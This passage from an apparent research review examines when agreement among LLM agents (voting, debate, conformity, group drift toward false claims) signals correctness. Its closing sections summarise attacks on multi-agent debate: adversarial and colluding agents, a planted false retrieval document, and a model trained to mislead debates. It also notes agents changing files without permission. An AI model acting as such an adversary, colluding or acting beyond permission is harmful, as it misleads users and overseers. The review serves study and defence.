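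The formula's inputs are measured on the same questions whose outcome it predicts, though Liu calls it parameter-free because the inputs are not adjusted to fit the result. When Liu took the wrong-answer probabilities from the other six benchmarks instead, the average error was 2.4 points, but accuracy and correlation still came from the benchmark being predicted. To use the formula on a new task, a developer therefore needs labelled questions from that task, and Liu estimates that a few hundred are enough.

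The largest miss is on AIME-2025, where the formula predicted 53.1% and the panel scored 43.3%. This could be chance, since the test has 30 problems and Liu's 90% interval for the prediction runs from 40% to 66%. But the formula also counts every tie for first place as a success if the right answer is among those tied. A real panel can't do that, because when one model is right and the other three each give a different wrong answer, the votes don't show which answer is right. The panel was right on all 12 AIME-2025 problems where at least three models agreed, and on one of the other 18.

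The tie rule also matters in the five-agent example. With s = 0.5, the formula gives the vote an accuracy of 85.0%, which falls to 80.8% if the panel breaks ties at random. The rule makes the formula overestimate accuracy when agents often disagree, but it is not the only source of error. The formula underestimated the accuracy of a stronger panel on AIME-2024, predicting 79.1% when the panel scored 90.0%.

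A more basic problem with the GPQA and MMLU-Pro results is that the panel's scores are surprisingly low. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Kim (2026) ran 30 models on a random sample of MMLU-Pro, and they averaged 75.3%, while Liu's panel scored 45.8%. (This is not the Kim whose team compared more than 350 models.) Liu says that the grading matched option letters, yet the GPQA mistakes Liu describes are free-text answers, such as "1900 kJ/mol" where the key had the same quantity per gram. Two of the six unanimous GPQA errors were correct answers in a different format. If MMLU-Pro has many such cases, its true shared-error floor is well below 14.3%.

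### Five voting rules without a consistent gain

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion about voting. They put yes/no and true/false questions to five open models with between 4 billion and 235 billion parameters, and drew 25 samples per model at each of two temperatures. They then combined the answers within each model and across all five, which gave up to 125 votes per question. The questions came from four sources:

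- BoolQ, a set of factual questions (100 used)
- Com2Sense, which asks whether an everyday scenario makes sense (100 used)
- Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions (the 35 with yes/no answers)
- forecasts of events after the models' training data ended (100 used)

They tried five ways of combining the answers, and none consistently beat a single answer. The first was a plain majority vote. Two used the confidence each model stated on a scale from 0 to 100, either taking the most confident answer or weighting every vote by confidence. The fourth weighted votes by how popular the model expected the answer to be, and the fifth was the "surprisingly popular" rule.

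Weighting by confidence can correct a majority only if the agents in the minority are right and more confident than the others. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that stated confidence followed expected agreement almost as closely as it followed accuracy. Models were often confident in the wrong answer that most of the panel gave, so the weights reinforced it.

Under the surprisingly popular rule, each agent gives its answer and predicts how the others will vote. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than predicted. Suppose the question is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. The capital is Harrisburg, but 80% of people say yes and expect 95% to agree with them. The 20% who know the truth also know that the mistake is common, and predict 80% for yes. The average prediction for yes is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 80% = 92%. Only 80% vote yes, so no gets more votes than predicted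 and the rule picks it.

The rule works only when a minority answers correctly and predicts that the majority will answer incorrectly. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues rarely found such a minority among the models. On Humanity's Last Exam, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right 80% of the time. The opposite of a typical single answer would also usually have been right, since single answers were right only 10–28% of the time. On the other sets, the opposite of the rule's recommendation was right about half the time. An appendix reports large gains from the rule on Humanity's Last Exam, but the results for individual models show none.

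These experiments are weaker evidence against voting than the overall conclusion suggests. Humanity's Last Exam excludes questions that leading models could answer, so shared failures on it partly reflect how the questions were chosen. On the forecasts, single answers were right 49–53% of the time, so voting could improve accuracy by almost nothing, whether or not errors were correlated. On BoolQ, voting raised one model from 74.0% to 79.9% and another from 74.8% to 77.0%, and left the other three unchanged. With 100 questions, the margins of error are eight to ten points either way.

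The Com2Sense results look wrong. Voting appears to have lowered the accuracy of three of the four models tested by 23 or 24 points each, with GPT-oss-120B falling from 65.0% to 41.2%. For this to happen, its samples would have to be right about 40% of the time on the questions that the vote got wrong. With splits that close, the majority answer should often change in a new batch of samples, but it changed in only 1.5% of Com2Sense cases when the researchers changed the temperature. A difference in how they scored single answers and votes seems more likely than a real loss of this size.

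### High agreement on wrong answers

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses larger samples and looks at the agreement level itself. Fifty-three graduate students drew 50 samples per question from three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on GPQA and AIME problems, 265,000 in total. The table shows how often the majority answer on GPQA was right, first overall and then when at least 80% of the samples agreed.

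| Model | Results with at least 80% agreement | Right, all results | Right, at least 80% agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 59% | 52% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, reasoning step by step | 59% | 58% | 72% |
| GPT-4.1 | 77% | 48% | 52% |

GPT-4.1 agreed with itself most often, but seeing high agreement raised the probability that its answer was correct by only four percentage points, from 48% to 52%. For the smaller mini model with step-by-step reasoning, the increase was 14 points.

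Some of the agreement reflected an option's position rather than its content. On 48 questions, each asked with the options in three different orders, GPT-4.1's majority chose the same content in all three orders only 56% of the time, and mini's did so 35% of the time.

The students wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions, and some GPQA questions seem to have faulty answer keys. In a smaller rerun with recorded versions, GPT-4.1's answers again agreed with each other more than mini's did but were no more accurate. Newer models also made confident mistakes. In a check on 48 questions, 36% of Claude Opus 4.7's high-agreement answers were wrong.

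Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency*, reanalysed the students' data to find out why wrong answers attract so much agreement. For each question, they used other runs to estimate how often the model gave each answer, then simulated 50 independent draws at those rates. When the simulated majority was wrong, agreement was 81–93% of the level in the real data on GPQA and 59–78% on AIME. The remaining difference may come from the students' prompts, since one student's wording affects all 50 samples in a run. With five open models and one fixed prompt, the simulation reproduced essentially all of the agreement on both tests.

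A stable preference for one answer therefore explains most of the agreement on wrong answers. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports the same problem for small models on hard science questions. Voting lowered accuracy on most of the questions, and agreement did not indicate when voting was safe.

### Where the results fit together

The answer format explains much of the difference between Liu's findings and those of Denisov-Blanch and colleagues. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues describe yes/no questions as the most favourable case for voting, but in Liu's model they are the least favourable, because any two wrong agents give the same answer. With five agents at 70% accuracy and a correlation of 0.4, the model predicts that a yes/no vote will be right 72.9% of the time, about three percentage points more often than a single agent. An experiment with 100 questions would probably be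 too small to detect that gain.

The prompt also affects how well agreement predicts a correct answer. Liu asked for numbered steps, while Denisov-Blanch and colleagues asked for only the word yes or no. In a direct comparison in the students' data, step-by-step reasoning cut the error rate of mini's high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%.

The studies also compare voting with different baselines. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues use the average single answer, Liu mainly uses repeated samples from one model, and Kim uses the best member of the panel, which is harder to beat. A vote beat the best member in only 10% of the 4,060 possible trios of the 30 models. The figure rose to 19% when Kim picked the best member using half of the questions and measured accuracy on the other half. Yet every trio had questions that the best member got wrong and another member got right, so the panels contained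 useful answers that the vote failed to pick out. Liu also acknowledges that a vote does not beat the strongest model when the members' abilities are very unequal.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) proves that if a rule picks one agent's answer to each question, its accuracy can't exceed the share of questions that at least one agent answers correctly. In the five-agent example, all five agents are wrong on 7.6% of questions, so the limit is 92.4%.

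### Where they still conflict

Combining answers can improve accuracy in mathematics even when no program checks the candidates. Wang and colleagues raised accuracy on grade-school problems by 18 points with a simple vote, and Liu's panels improved on harder problems. Both used the answer key only to score the result. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues argue that combining answers works in mathematics because a program can discard the wrong candidates, but that can't fully explain these gains.

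They also conclude that no rule based only on agreement or confidence can reliably tell a unanimous correct answer from a unanimous wrong one. This is true of a single question when only the votes are known. But a developer who has tested the panel on similar questions knows how often its unanimous answers are right. This rate can be 99.5%, as on MATH-500, or 77%, as on GPQA.

It is less clear how often different models share mistakes on hard science questions. Liu's measurements for GPQA imply that two wrong models give the same answer about 34% of the time, almost exactly what random choice among three wrong options would produce. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, GPT-4.1 and three Claude models matched on 50–71% of the GPQA questions that both got wrong, although each comparison covers only 12 to 15 questions. If Liu's models answered in free text, as the paper's examples suggest,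 the two figures measure different things. Testing one panel of models on the same GPQA questions with and without the answer options would show how much of the difference comes from the format.

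## Agreement after agents have exchanged messages

A developer can measure how often a panel's unanimous first-round answers are right, but can't apply that rate to unanimous answers given after the agents have exchanged messages. An agent that sees the others' answers may come to agree with them because they pointed out a mistake or, without any new evidence, because they outnumber it. Researchers call the second kind of change conformity.

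In *One Axis, No Brake*, Hu asked a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, why an ice cube melts in a person's hand. The model correctly answered that heat moves from the hand to the ice. It switched after it was shown that three other agents had all chosen the opposite answer, without seeing their reasons, so a log of the final answers would show four agents in agreement.

### The same accuracy with more agreement

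Suppose the pharmacy tests its panel on 100 questions. In the first round, the agents are unanimous on 60 and wrong on three of those. They disagree on the other 40, and the majority is right on 24 of those. The agents then discuss every question, and wherever they disagreed, the minority joins the majority.

| | First round | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Unanimous answers | 60 | 100 |
| Unanimous answers that are wrong | 3 | 19 |
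| Error rate of unanimous answers | 5% | 19% |
| Questions on which the majority is right | 81 | 81 |

Agreement has reached 100%, but accuracy is still 81% because the majority answer to each question has not changed. The error rate of unanimous answers has almost quadrupled. The 40 disputed questions, on which the majority was wrong 40% of the time, now look the same as the 60 easy ones. The pharmacy can send those 40 to a pharmacist only if it saved the first-round answers.

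Discussion might also help the agents notice their mistake on some of the 16 disputed questions where the majority was wrong, or a persuasive dissenter might talk the others out of a right answer. Agreement could reach 100% in all these cases, so the developer needs other measurements to tell them apart.

### Measuring the effect of discussion

On a test with known answers, the developer can compare each agent's first-round answer with its final one and calculate three figures:

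- The change in agreement is the final agreement level minus the first-round level.
- The right-to-wrong rate is the share of right answers that become wrong.
- The wrong-to-right rate is the share of wrong answers that become right.

If a is the agents' average accuracy before the discussion, then:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × wrong-to-right rate − a × right-to-wrong rate

The two rates have different denominators, so comparing them directly can mislead. Suppose agents are right 80% of the time, and discussion spoils 5% of their right answers and corrects 15% of their wrong ones. They lose 0.8 × 5 = 4 percentage points and gain 0.2 × 15 = 3. Accuracy falls by one point, even though discussion is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one. To stay at 80%, these agents would have to correct wrong answers at four times the rate they spoil right ones.

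Models also change their answers when someone just asks them again. The developer therefore needs a control in which each agent reconsiders alone, with the same instructions and number of rounds, but sees only its own earlier answer. The difference between the results with and without messages is the effect of the messages. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) describes a more detailed version by Hao and colleagues, who compare agents that reconsider alone, agents that see only the others' positions, and agents that also see the others' reasoning. This comparison helps to separate the influence of a majority from the influence of its arguments.

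### The martingale argument

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *Debate or Vote*, give a mathematical argument that discussion alone doesn't make agents more accurate on average. In their model, each agent keeps a tally of support for every possible answer. It gives an answer with a probability equal to that answer's share of the tally, and after each round it adds the answers it has just seen. (Formally, the tallies are the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which describes uncertainty about a set of probabilities.)

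Take an agent whose tally is 6 for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so it answers correctly with probability 0.6. It sees one answer from another agent with the same tally. With probability 0.6 that answer is right, and the first agent's chance of being right rises to 7/11. With probability 0.4 it is wrong, and the chance falls to 6/11. The expected result is:

0.6 × 7/11 + 0.4 × 6/11 = 0.6

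The agent's chance of being right will change, but the expected change is zero. Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a martingale. A gambler's money in a fair game is another example, since it goes up and down but the gambler doesn't gain or lose on average.

Discussion may change the agents' answers substantially on a particular question, but over many questions the improvements and losses cancel out. Agreement rises because the agents add many of the same answers to their tallies, which makes the tallies more alike.

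A vote, however, improves accuracy without any discussion. If five agents with the tally above answer separately, the majority is right 68.3% of the time. When each agent then adds all five answers to its tally and they vote again, this falls slightly to 67.5%, because the agents have become less independent. In experiments on seven benchmarks, Choi and colleagues also found that voting accounted for most of the gains usually credited to debate.

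The argument assumes that the tally counts only answers, so sound reasoning has no more influence than poor reasoning. If right answers tend to come with more convincing reasons, discussion will raise the agents' chance of being right. The argument also assumes that the agents receive no new information, such as a search result or the output of a program. Finally, the calculation above gives both agents the same chance of being right. When a strong agent talks to a weak one, the weak agent improves and the strong one gets worse, and their average stays the same only if they influence each other equally.

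Agents that always join the majority don't fit the model either. Suppose the five independent agents from the start of this report, each right 70% of the time, all adopt the majority's answer. Each is then right 83.7% of the time, which is almost 14 percentage points better than before but no better than a vote on their first-round answers. To find out whether discussion helps a panel, a developer has to compare the panel's final answer with the first-round vote, since a comparison with a single agent would credit the discussion with the benefit of voting.

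### Ten copies of a small model

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested debate against the control described above. Ten copies of one model answered a question, and each then revised its answer twice, either after reading the other nine copies' answers and shortened reasoning or after seeing only its own earlier answer. They used three small models and two tests. GSM-Hard puts awkwardly large numbers into grade-school maths problems, and MMLU-Hard is a selection of difficult multiple-choice questions from subjects such as college physics and accounting. The table compares the two conditions after the last round.

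| | Agreement, debate / alone | Average agent right, debate / alone | Vote right, debate / alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.5% / 73.0% | 56.1% / 54.0% | 58.8% / 61.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.6% / 46.5% | 36.9% / 32.2% | 39.3% / 41.0% |
| GSM-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 42.3% / 55.2% | 14.4% / 37.3% | 20.7% / 48.3% |
| MMLU-Hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 90.1% / 81.7% | 59.9% / 62.2% | 60.7% / 66.7% |
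| MMLU-Hard, Llama-3.1-8B | 79.6% / 64.0% | 43.8% / 42.4% | 45.0% / 47.7% |
| MMLU-Hard, Ministral-3-8B | 83.5% / 84.1% | 59.0% / 63.5% | 62.0% / 65.3% |

For Qwen and Llama, debate raised agreement by 8 to 21 points more than reconsidering alone did, but the panel's vote was less accurate after debate. In three of these four cases, the average agent was more accurate after debating than after working alone, but voting then improved accuracy by less. On GSM-Hard, voting raised Qwen's accuracy by 7.0 points when the agents had worked alone and by only 2.7 points when they had debated. One would expect this if debate mostly moved agents towards the majority.

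Ten Qwen agents that revised their answers alone and then voted were right on 61.0% of the GSM-Hard problems, compared with 58.8% for the debating panel. A single first answer was right on 25.6%, so debate would have looked very successful without this control. When Bertalanič and Fortuna had agents read reasoning about unrelated problems between rounds, the panel scored 63.2%. Debate used between 2 and 3.5 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that models read and write) as revising alone.

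Some of these results are better supported than others. The differences for Llama are not statistically significant. Qwen answered 1,017 questions on GSM-Hard, but the other five rows use only 100 questions, and the reported margins count three runs on the same questions as 300 separate questions. Ministral's collapse on GSM-Hard may be largely a technical fault. The agents had only 350 tokens for each answer, and on MMLU-Hard the same limit made 82% of Ministral's answers unreadable before the researchers raised it. Ministral's 70% right-to-wrong rate on GSM-Hard, the most striking figure in the paper, is therefore hard to interpret.

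On MMLU-Hard, exchanging messages left the average accuracy of Qwen's agents almost unchanged. The agents changed 12.9% of their right answers to wrong ones and corrected 18.9% of their wrong ones. Since about 60% of their answers were right, they lost roughly 0.6 × 12.9 = 7.7 percentage points and gained 0.4 × 18.9 = 7.6. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as a net improvement that the vote then cancelled, but there was no improvement to cancel. The result is close to the balance expected under the martingale argument.

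Their measure probably overstates conformity. They report that Qwen's agents adopted the previous round's most common answer 85.5% of the time on MMLU-Hard. If 60% of the answers were right and 87% of those stayed right, at least half of the agents kept the same answer, so many of the 85.5% must already have held the most common one. A better measure would take the share of disagreeing agents that switched to the most common answer and subtract the share that did so when reconsidering alone.

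### Saying "I agree" without changing the answer

Qian studied more recent models, including three versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, and found that their answers rarely changed. Groups of two or three agents discussed 50 questions from international opinion surveys, such as whether university matters more for boys than for girls. At each turn, an agent replied to one message, labelled how far it agreed with that message, and gave its current answer to the survey question. At some turns Qian told the agent to look for common ground, and at others to test the other agent's position and avoid easy agreement.

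The instructions greatly affected how much agreement the agents expressed. Agents claimed strong agreement in 71–96% of replies under friendly instructions, compared with 10–19% under hostile ones. But in 92–97% of comparisons, an agent's last answer matched its first. When Qian secretly told one agent to oppose the other's main conclusion, the second agent changed its answer in 7.7% of cases, hardly more than the 6.4% in the ordinary debates.

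If a system checks for consensus by asking its agents whether they agree, their replies would partly reflect the tone of the system's instructions. The system should instead ask each agent for its answer to the original question and compare the answers.

When agents changed their answers, they usually conceded openly. When an agent strongly agreed with another agent's objection, it changed its answer in every case if both agents were GPT-5.6 models, and in 55% of cases if the group mixed models from different companies. These figures come from only 16 to 20 turns per type of group. In one example, an agent switched after another pointed out how people ordinarily read the survey question, which the first agent had overlooked.

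The low rate of change doesn't prove that newer models resist conformity on factual questions. Even with no instruction about tone, agents strongly agreed with 65–92% of the messages they received, so they often had little to argue about. The questions also had no right answers, so Qian could not tell whether the changes were improvements.

### Groups that start with the wrong answer

Hu tested groups of small models on questions that have right answers, and the result depended heavily on how many agents were right at the start. One of the two tests was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. When most of the group began with the right answer, the final consensus was right 71–100% of the time, depending on the run. When most began with a wrong answer, it was right 0–32% of the time. In a simple model based on how individual agents revise their answers, the tipping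 point was 36–39% of agents right. A group with a slight wrong majority could therefore still recover, but a group with a large one usually agreed unanimously on a wrong answer.

Groups of 6 and 24 agents had similar results. Groups that mixed models were less accurate than their best member in all three runs.

Hu points out that a change is harmful exactly when the agent's original answer was right, so a filter that blocks harmful changes and keeps corrections would have to distinguish right original answers from wrong ones. The best signals available, such as a model's stated confidence or the probabilities behind its answer, ranked a right answer above a wrong one 64–89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hu estimates that a filter would need about 96% to prevent the groups from settling on wrong answers.

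In a separate test, agents changed a right answer to a wrong one about 2.2 times as often when they saw a unanimous wrong group as when they saw a divided one. A summary that reports only the majority's view may therefore increase conformity by hiding the dissenters. But this test measured only social pressure. The agents saw how many others had chosen each answer but none of their arguments, so the test can't show how often a good argument would have corrected a mistake.

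### Where debate corrects more errors than it causes

*CRAwDAD* (Vamosi, 2026) found a large benefit from debate on problems where one agent can point to a specific error in another's reasoning. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-32B and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, answered 10,112 yes/no questions about cause and effect. One model answered first, the other accepted the answer or objected, and they then exchanged up to two more messages. Accuracy rose from 84.2% to 89.4% for Qwen3 and from 78.0% to 87.5% for DeepSeek-R1. When the models disagreed, debate corrected far more errors than it introduced.

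In one example, talent and hard work each help students get into elite institutions, and the two are negatively correlated among those admitted. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that talent affects how hard the students work. Qwen3 replied that the correlation comes from looking only at admitted students, since those with less talent needed to work harder to get in. DeepSeek-R1 then changed its answer. A tally of answers can't show that it did so because of a flaw in its reasoning that it could check.

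The largest gains came on the hardest questions, which ask what would have happened if something had been different. The results don't show how much of the improvement came from the exchange. Vamosi compared the final answers with each model's initial ones, but a second attempt by the same model alone might also have corrected some errors. The second model also saw the first model's reasoning before responding, so it never gave an independent answer. The two models agreed immediately on 93% of the easiest questions, but some of that agreement could be conformity.

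The instructions for the debate matter too. In *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025) asked pairs of different models to find mistakes in other models' responses. The models in a pair often made different mistakes, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe could have avoided 18–77% of the better model's errors, depending on the pair and the task. But when the two models tried to reach consensus, they usually did about as well as the average of the two working separately. The stronger model sometimes gave up a correct judgement to agree with the weaker one.

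Chen and colleagues then told the agents to supply evidence the other had missed, quote the material exactly and look for weaknesses in their own claims. A judge model read the whole discussion, including any remaining disagreement, and gave the final answer. This was the only type of debate that beat the stronger model working alone on average over six pairs, although it did no better for at least one pair. It also beat repeated sampling from a single model at the same cost.

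A judge who sees only what the agents agreed on provably can't do better than an ideal judge who sees the full discussion. The pharmacy example shows why, since the first-round split separated 60 fairly safe questions from 40 doubtful ones and the final consensus removed that information. A long discussion may mislead a real judge, so the proof doesn't guarantee that reading all of it will help.

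### Conventions in large groups

Large groups of agents can reach unanimity even when no answer is correct. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had agents play a naming game. Randomly paired agents each pick a name from the same list without seeing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Each agent remembers only its own recent encounters and isn't told what the wider population is doing, yet the whole population can settle on one name.

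The agents settled on some names more often than others, even when individual agents showed no preference at the start. Ashery and colleagues also added committed agents that always used a different name. Once there were enough of them, the rest of the population switched to that name. The number needed varied between models.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-word version of the game to study how group size affects the outcome. Each agent remembers its last five encounters, which allows 1,365 possible memories. The researchers recorded the probability that a model would choose each word given each memory, then used these probabilities to simulate large groups. Checks against groups of real models gave similar results.

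Interaction could strengthen an individual preference, create one where none existed, or reverse it. Llama 3.1 on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". GPT-4o had no initial preference between "White" and "African", yet its groups increasingly favoured "African" as they grew:

| Agents in the group | Groups that settled on "African" |
|---|---|
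| 3 | 59.9% |
| 10 | 72.0% |
| 100 | 98.1% |
| 1,000 | 100% |

In a small group, a few chance matches early on can decide which word the agents settle on. In a large group, chance matches average out, and a slight tendency in how the model responds to its past encounters leads the agents to the same word every time. The group size at which this happens ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. In two cases, large Llama groups failed to settle on either word.

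Agreement among 1,000 agents in this game is therefore no better evidence for a word than agreement among ten. It shows only that the model has a tendency that repeated interaction amplifies. Flint and colleagues did not test factual questions, where knowing the right answer could counteract such a tendency. But their results show that testing one agent or a small group may not reveal how a large group of the same model will behave.

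### Drift towards false claims

In *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, Dhayalkar (2026) looked for a similar effect on factual claims. He tested eight open models, with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters, on 45 claims: 15 true, 15 uncertain, and 15 common falsehoods, such as the idea that goldfish have a three-second memory. Each model saw a conversation in which it had already stated its confidence in a claim, such as 20%. A new message then reported another agent's confidence, such as 80%, and Dhayalkar calculated the model's revised confidence from the probabilities it gave to each possible digit. He repeated this with different numbers and wordings, and with no message from another agent as a control, for a total of 73,080 measurements.

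In the standard mathematical theory of consensus, agents converge by averaging their opinions. If one agent is 40% confident and another 60%, they might both move to 50%. Their average stays the same, so a group ends up near the average of its starting opinions. The martingale argument relies on a similar balance, but only on average.

When the two agents' opinions were at least 30 points apart, between 5% and 24% of a model's revisions moved away from the other agent's view. Many revisions also ended outside the range between the two opinions, partly because the model was asked again. For Llama-3.1-8B, 41.4% of revisions ended outside the range, but only 3.7% of revisions did so in the direction opposite to the one its confidence moved when it was asked again without a message.

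Small imbalances of this kind can add up. Suppose the two agents at 40% and 60% both move to 52% instead of 50%. Their average has risen by two points without any new evidence. If every round of conversation adds two points, the starting opinions affect how long the drift takes but not where it ends. A group that starts at an average of 30% will reach 90% after 30 rounds, and a group that starts at 50% will reach it after 20.

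Dhayalkar used the measurements to simulate groups of 10,000 agents for 30 rounds. In each round, every agent heard from one randomly chosen neighbour. Four of the eight models drifted towards believing false claims. The two smallest, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, became more confident in true and false claims about equally, so they simply had a general bias towards agreement. Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B ended up believing the false claims in 83% and 88% of their simulated runs. The other four models rejected the false claims, although Qwen2.5-3B did so only because it became less confident in claims generally, including a true one.

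The simple account of drift doesn't fully explain the results for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B. On average, both became slightly less confident in false claims after a single exchange, by 2.5 and 1.5 percentage points. But that average covers 15 false claims and gives equal weight to every combination of starting opinions, while the simulated groups discussed only four claims and their agents' opinions were not spread evenly over the combinations. If a model's confidence drifts up from 50% and down from 95%, its groups may settle between the two even though its average drift is negative. To predict where they settle, a developer would have to know the confidence level at which the drift changes direction.

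Changing which agents could talk to each other made almost no difference to the final average confidence. The wording of the messages mattered much more. With everything else identical, groups of Qwen2.5-3B agents ended at an average confidence of 30% when they stated their views assertively and 61% when they hedged.

Committed agents had less influence here than in the naming game. Fixing 10% of the agents at 95% confidence moved the final average by at most 15 points, but it often prevented consensus. For Llama, the share of runs that reached consensus fell from 100% to zero. Part of this drop may come from the definition of consensus, which required a standard deviation below 0.12. If 10% of a group stays at 95% and everyone else is at 50%, the standard deviation is 0.135. The incentives also differed, since agents in the naming game earned points for matching and these agents did not.

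The simulations clearly show a risk in groups of small models, but they are weaker evidence about the systems that companies now deploy. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters, and the agents exchanged statements of confidence without arguments or sources. The message about the other agent also came from a simulated user, and models may defer more to users than to other agents.

Dhayalkar simulated the 10,000 agents from the measured revisions, then checked the method against groups of 12 real agents over eight rounds. For every model, the method predicted individual revisions better than averaging did. In the real groups, average confidence in false claims ended at 73% for Qwen2.5-7B, 79% for Gemma-3-4B and 14% for Llama. A developer can run a smaller version of this check by having pairs of agents discuss claims known to be false and recording whether their average confidence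 rises.

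## Agreement as a sign of manipulation

Most of the groups described so far settled on wrong answers without anyone trying to mislead them. An adversary is an agent instructed to argue for a wrong answer. If it succeeds, the other agents adopt its answer and agreement rises, as it does when honest agents settle a question. To use agreement as a warning of manipulation, a developer has to know how the two cases differ.

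### Accuracy and agreement with the adversary

In *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack*, Amayuelas, Yang and colleagues (2024) measured both a debate's accuracy and the other agents' agreement with an adversary. Three copies of a model, one of them the adversary, debated using the method of Du and colleagues. The agents gave their first answers and then revised them over two more rounds, and the majority answer in the last round counted as the system's answer. The study used 100 questions from each of four tests: MMLU (general knowledge and reasoning), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedMCQA (medical entrance exams) and Scalr (legal reasoning about Supreme Court cases).

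Two formulas summarise each set of debates:

- change in accuracy = majority-vote accuracy in the last round − majority-vote accuracy in the first round
- change in agreement = share of the other agents giving the adversary's answer in the last round − the same share in the first round

Either value can rise or fall, which gives four combinations.

| Accuracy | Agreement with the adversary | Likely explanation | Where it occurred |
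|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | The adversary is persuading the others | GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B, Qwen 1.5 14B and Yi 1.5 9B, on all four tests |
| Falls | Falls | The group is getting worse, but not by adopting the adversary's answer | GPT-4o on MMLU and MedMCQA |
| Rises | Rises | The others adopt the adversary's answer on some questions but correct more mistakes elsewhere | Nowhere |
| Rises | Falls | The attack is failing | GPT-4o on TruthfulQA and Scalr |

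On TruthfulQA, the accuracy of GPT-3.5's majority vote fell from 47.2% to 21.6%, and the share of the other agents giving the adversary's answer rose from 22.7% to 62.8%. With GPT-4o, accuracy rose slightly, from 57.4% to 60.0%, and that share fell from 33.6% to 23.2%.

Amayuelas and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o resisted the adversary best. The accuracy figures support this, but the falls in agreement with the adversary are harder to interpret, because the adversary did not always give its assigned answer. On MMLU, GPT-4o's adversary gave the right answer 33% of the time in the first round and 16% in the last. Whenever it did, every honest agent that was also right counted as agreeing with it. The drop in the adversary's right answers could therefore explain the whole ten-point fall in agreement on that test. The honest agents' accuracy is clearer evidence of resistance, since it fell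 only from 85.0% to 83.5%.

Neither formula includes the damage an adversary does before anyone reads its arguments. Three independent agents that are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 78.4% of the time. If one of them always answers wrongly, the majority is right only when both of the others are, which happens 0.7² = 49% of the time. This 29-point loss is already present in the first round, so a developer who looks only at changes between rounds will miss it.

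Longer debates did not help on TruthfulQA. In debates of up to nine rounds, agents that had switched to a wrong answer did not switch back. Larger groups, of up to six agents, were more accurate overall but still lost accuracy from round to round. Warning the honest agents that someone might be misleading them helped only some models.

### What later studies add

The models in that study are now old, and some of the change between the first and last rounds may be revisions that agents would have made without an adversary. *MADBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026; not the Liu who modelled the shared-error floor) accounts for such revisions by running each task twice, once with an attack and once without. It counts an attack as successful only if the clean run gave the right answer and the attacked run did not.

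Most of the tests used GPT-4o. When three of five agents colluded, the final answer became wrong on 28.30% of the tasks that the clean run had answered correctly, yet only 3.26% of the honest agents that began with the right answer gave it up. Agreement with the adversaries therefore barely rose, and a developer watching for persuasion would have noticed little. Most of the damage came at the last step, when a model read all the responses and wrote the final answer. A majority vote would have done much worse, because the three colluding agents would have won whenever they kept to their shared answer. Two runs of the same task can differ by chance, so comparing pairs of clean runs would show how much of the 28.30% the attack caused.

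When Liu and colleagues planted a false document in the material that agents retrieve, debating agents gave wrong answers 74% as often as a single agent under the same attack. But in many tests, the debating agents read or changed files without permission more often than the single agent did. A check that compares only final answers can't detect these actions.

Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers*, found that the choice of measure can hide an adversary even when the right answers are known. They ran three-agent debates on hard mathematics problems and calculated two rates for the honest agents:

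- The harmful-revision rate is the share of changed answers that end up wrong.
- The flip rate covers the questions that every honest agent answered correctly at first. It is the share of those on which at least one honest agent is wrong at the end.

| Panel | Harmful-revision rate | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three honest Llama-3.1-70B agents | 89.1% | 13.6% |
| Two honest Llama agents and a Llama adversary | 87.2% | 30.8% |
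| One honest Llama agent, an honest gpt-oss-120b agent and a Llama adversary | 43.7% | 6.1% |

The adversary more than doubled the flip rate but left the harmful-revision rate almost unchanged, because nearly all the changes that honest Llama agents made were already harmful without it. The comparison understates the adversary's effect, since the clean panel has three honest agents that could flip on a question and the attacked panel has only two.

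The last row suggests that an honest agent from another model family protects a panel. The result may also reflect ability, since the replacement came from a different and possibly stronger model, and its own answers count towards both rates. With GPT-4.1 on the same problems, a GPT-4.1 adversary raised the flip rate only slightly, from 8.7% to 9.1%. On SciBench, a test of scientific problems, it raised the rate from 0.4% to 7.3%.

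*Persuasion from Within* (2026) tested a stronger attacker, a model trained to mislead a debate from inside. This model cut the honest agents' accuracy from about 68% to 25%, and three defences that filter the agents' messages raised it only to between 32% and 46%. Agents trained to withstand such an adversary were 68.8% accurate under attack and 71.3% accurate without one. GPT-4o's resistance in the 2024 study is therefore weak evidence of how a panel would fare against an adversary trained to mislead it.

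### When nobody knows who the adversary is

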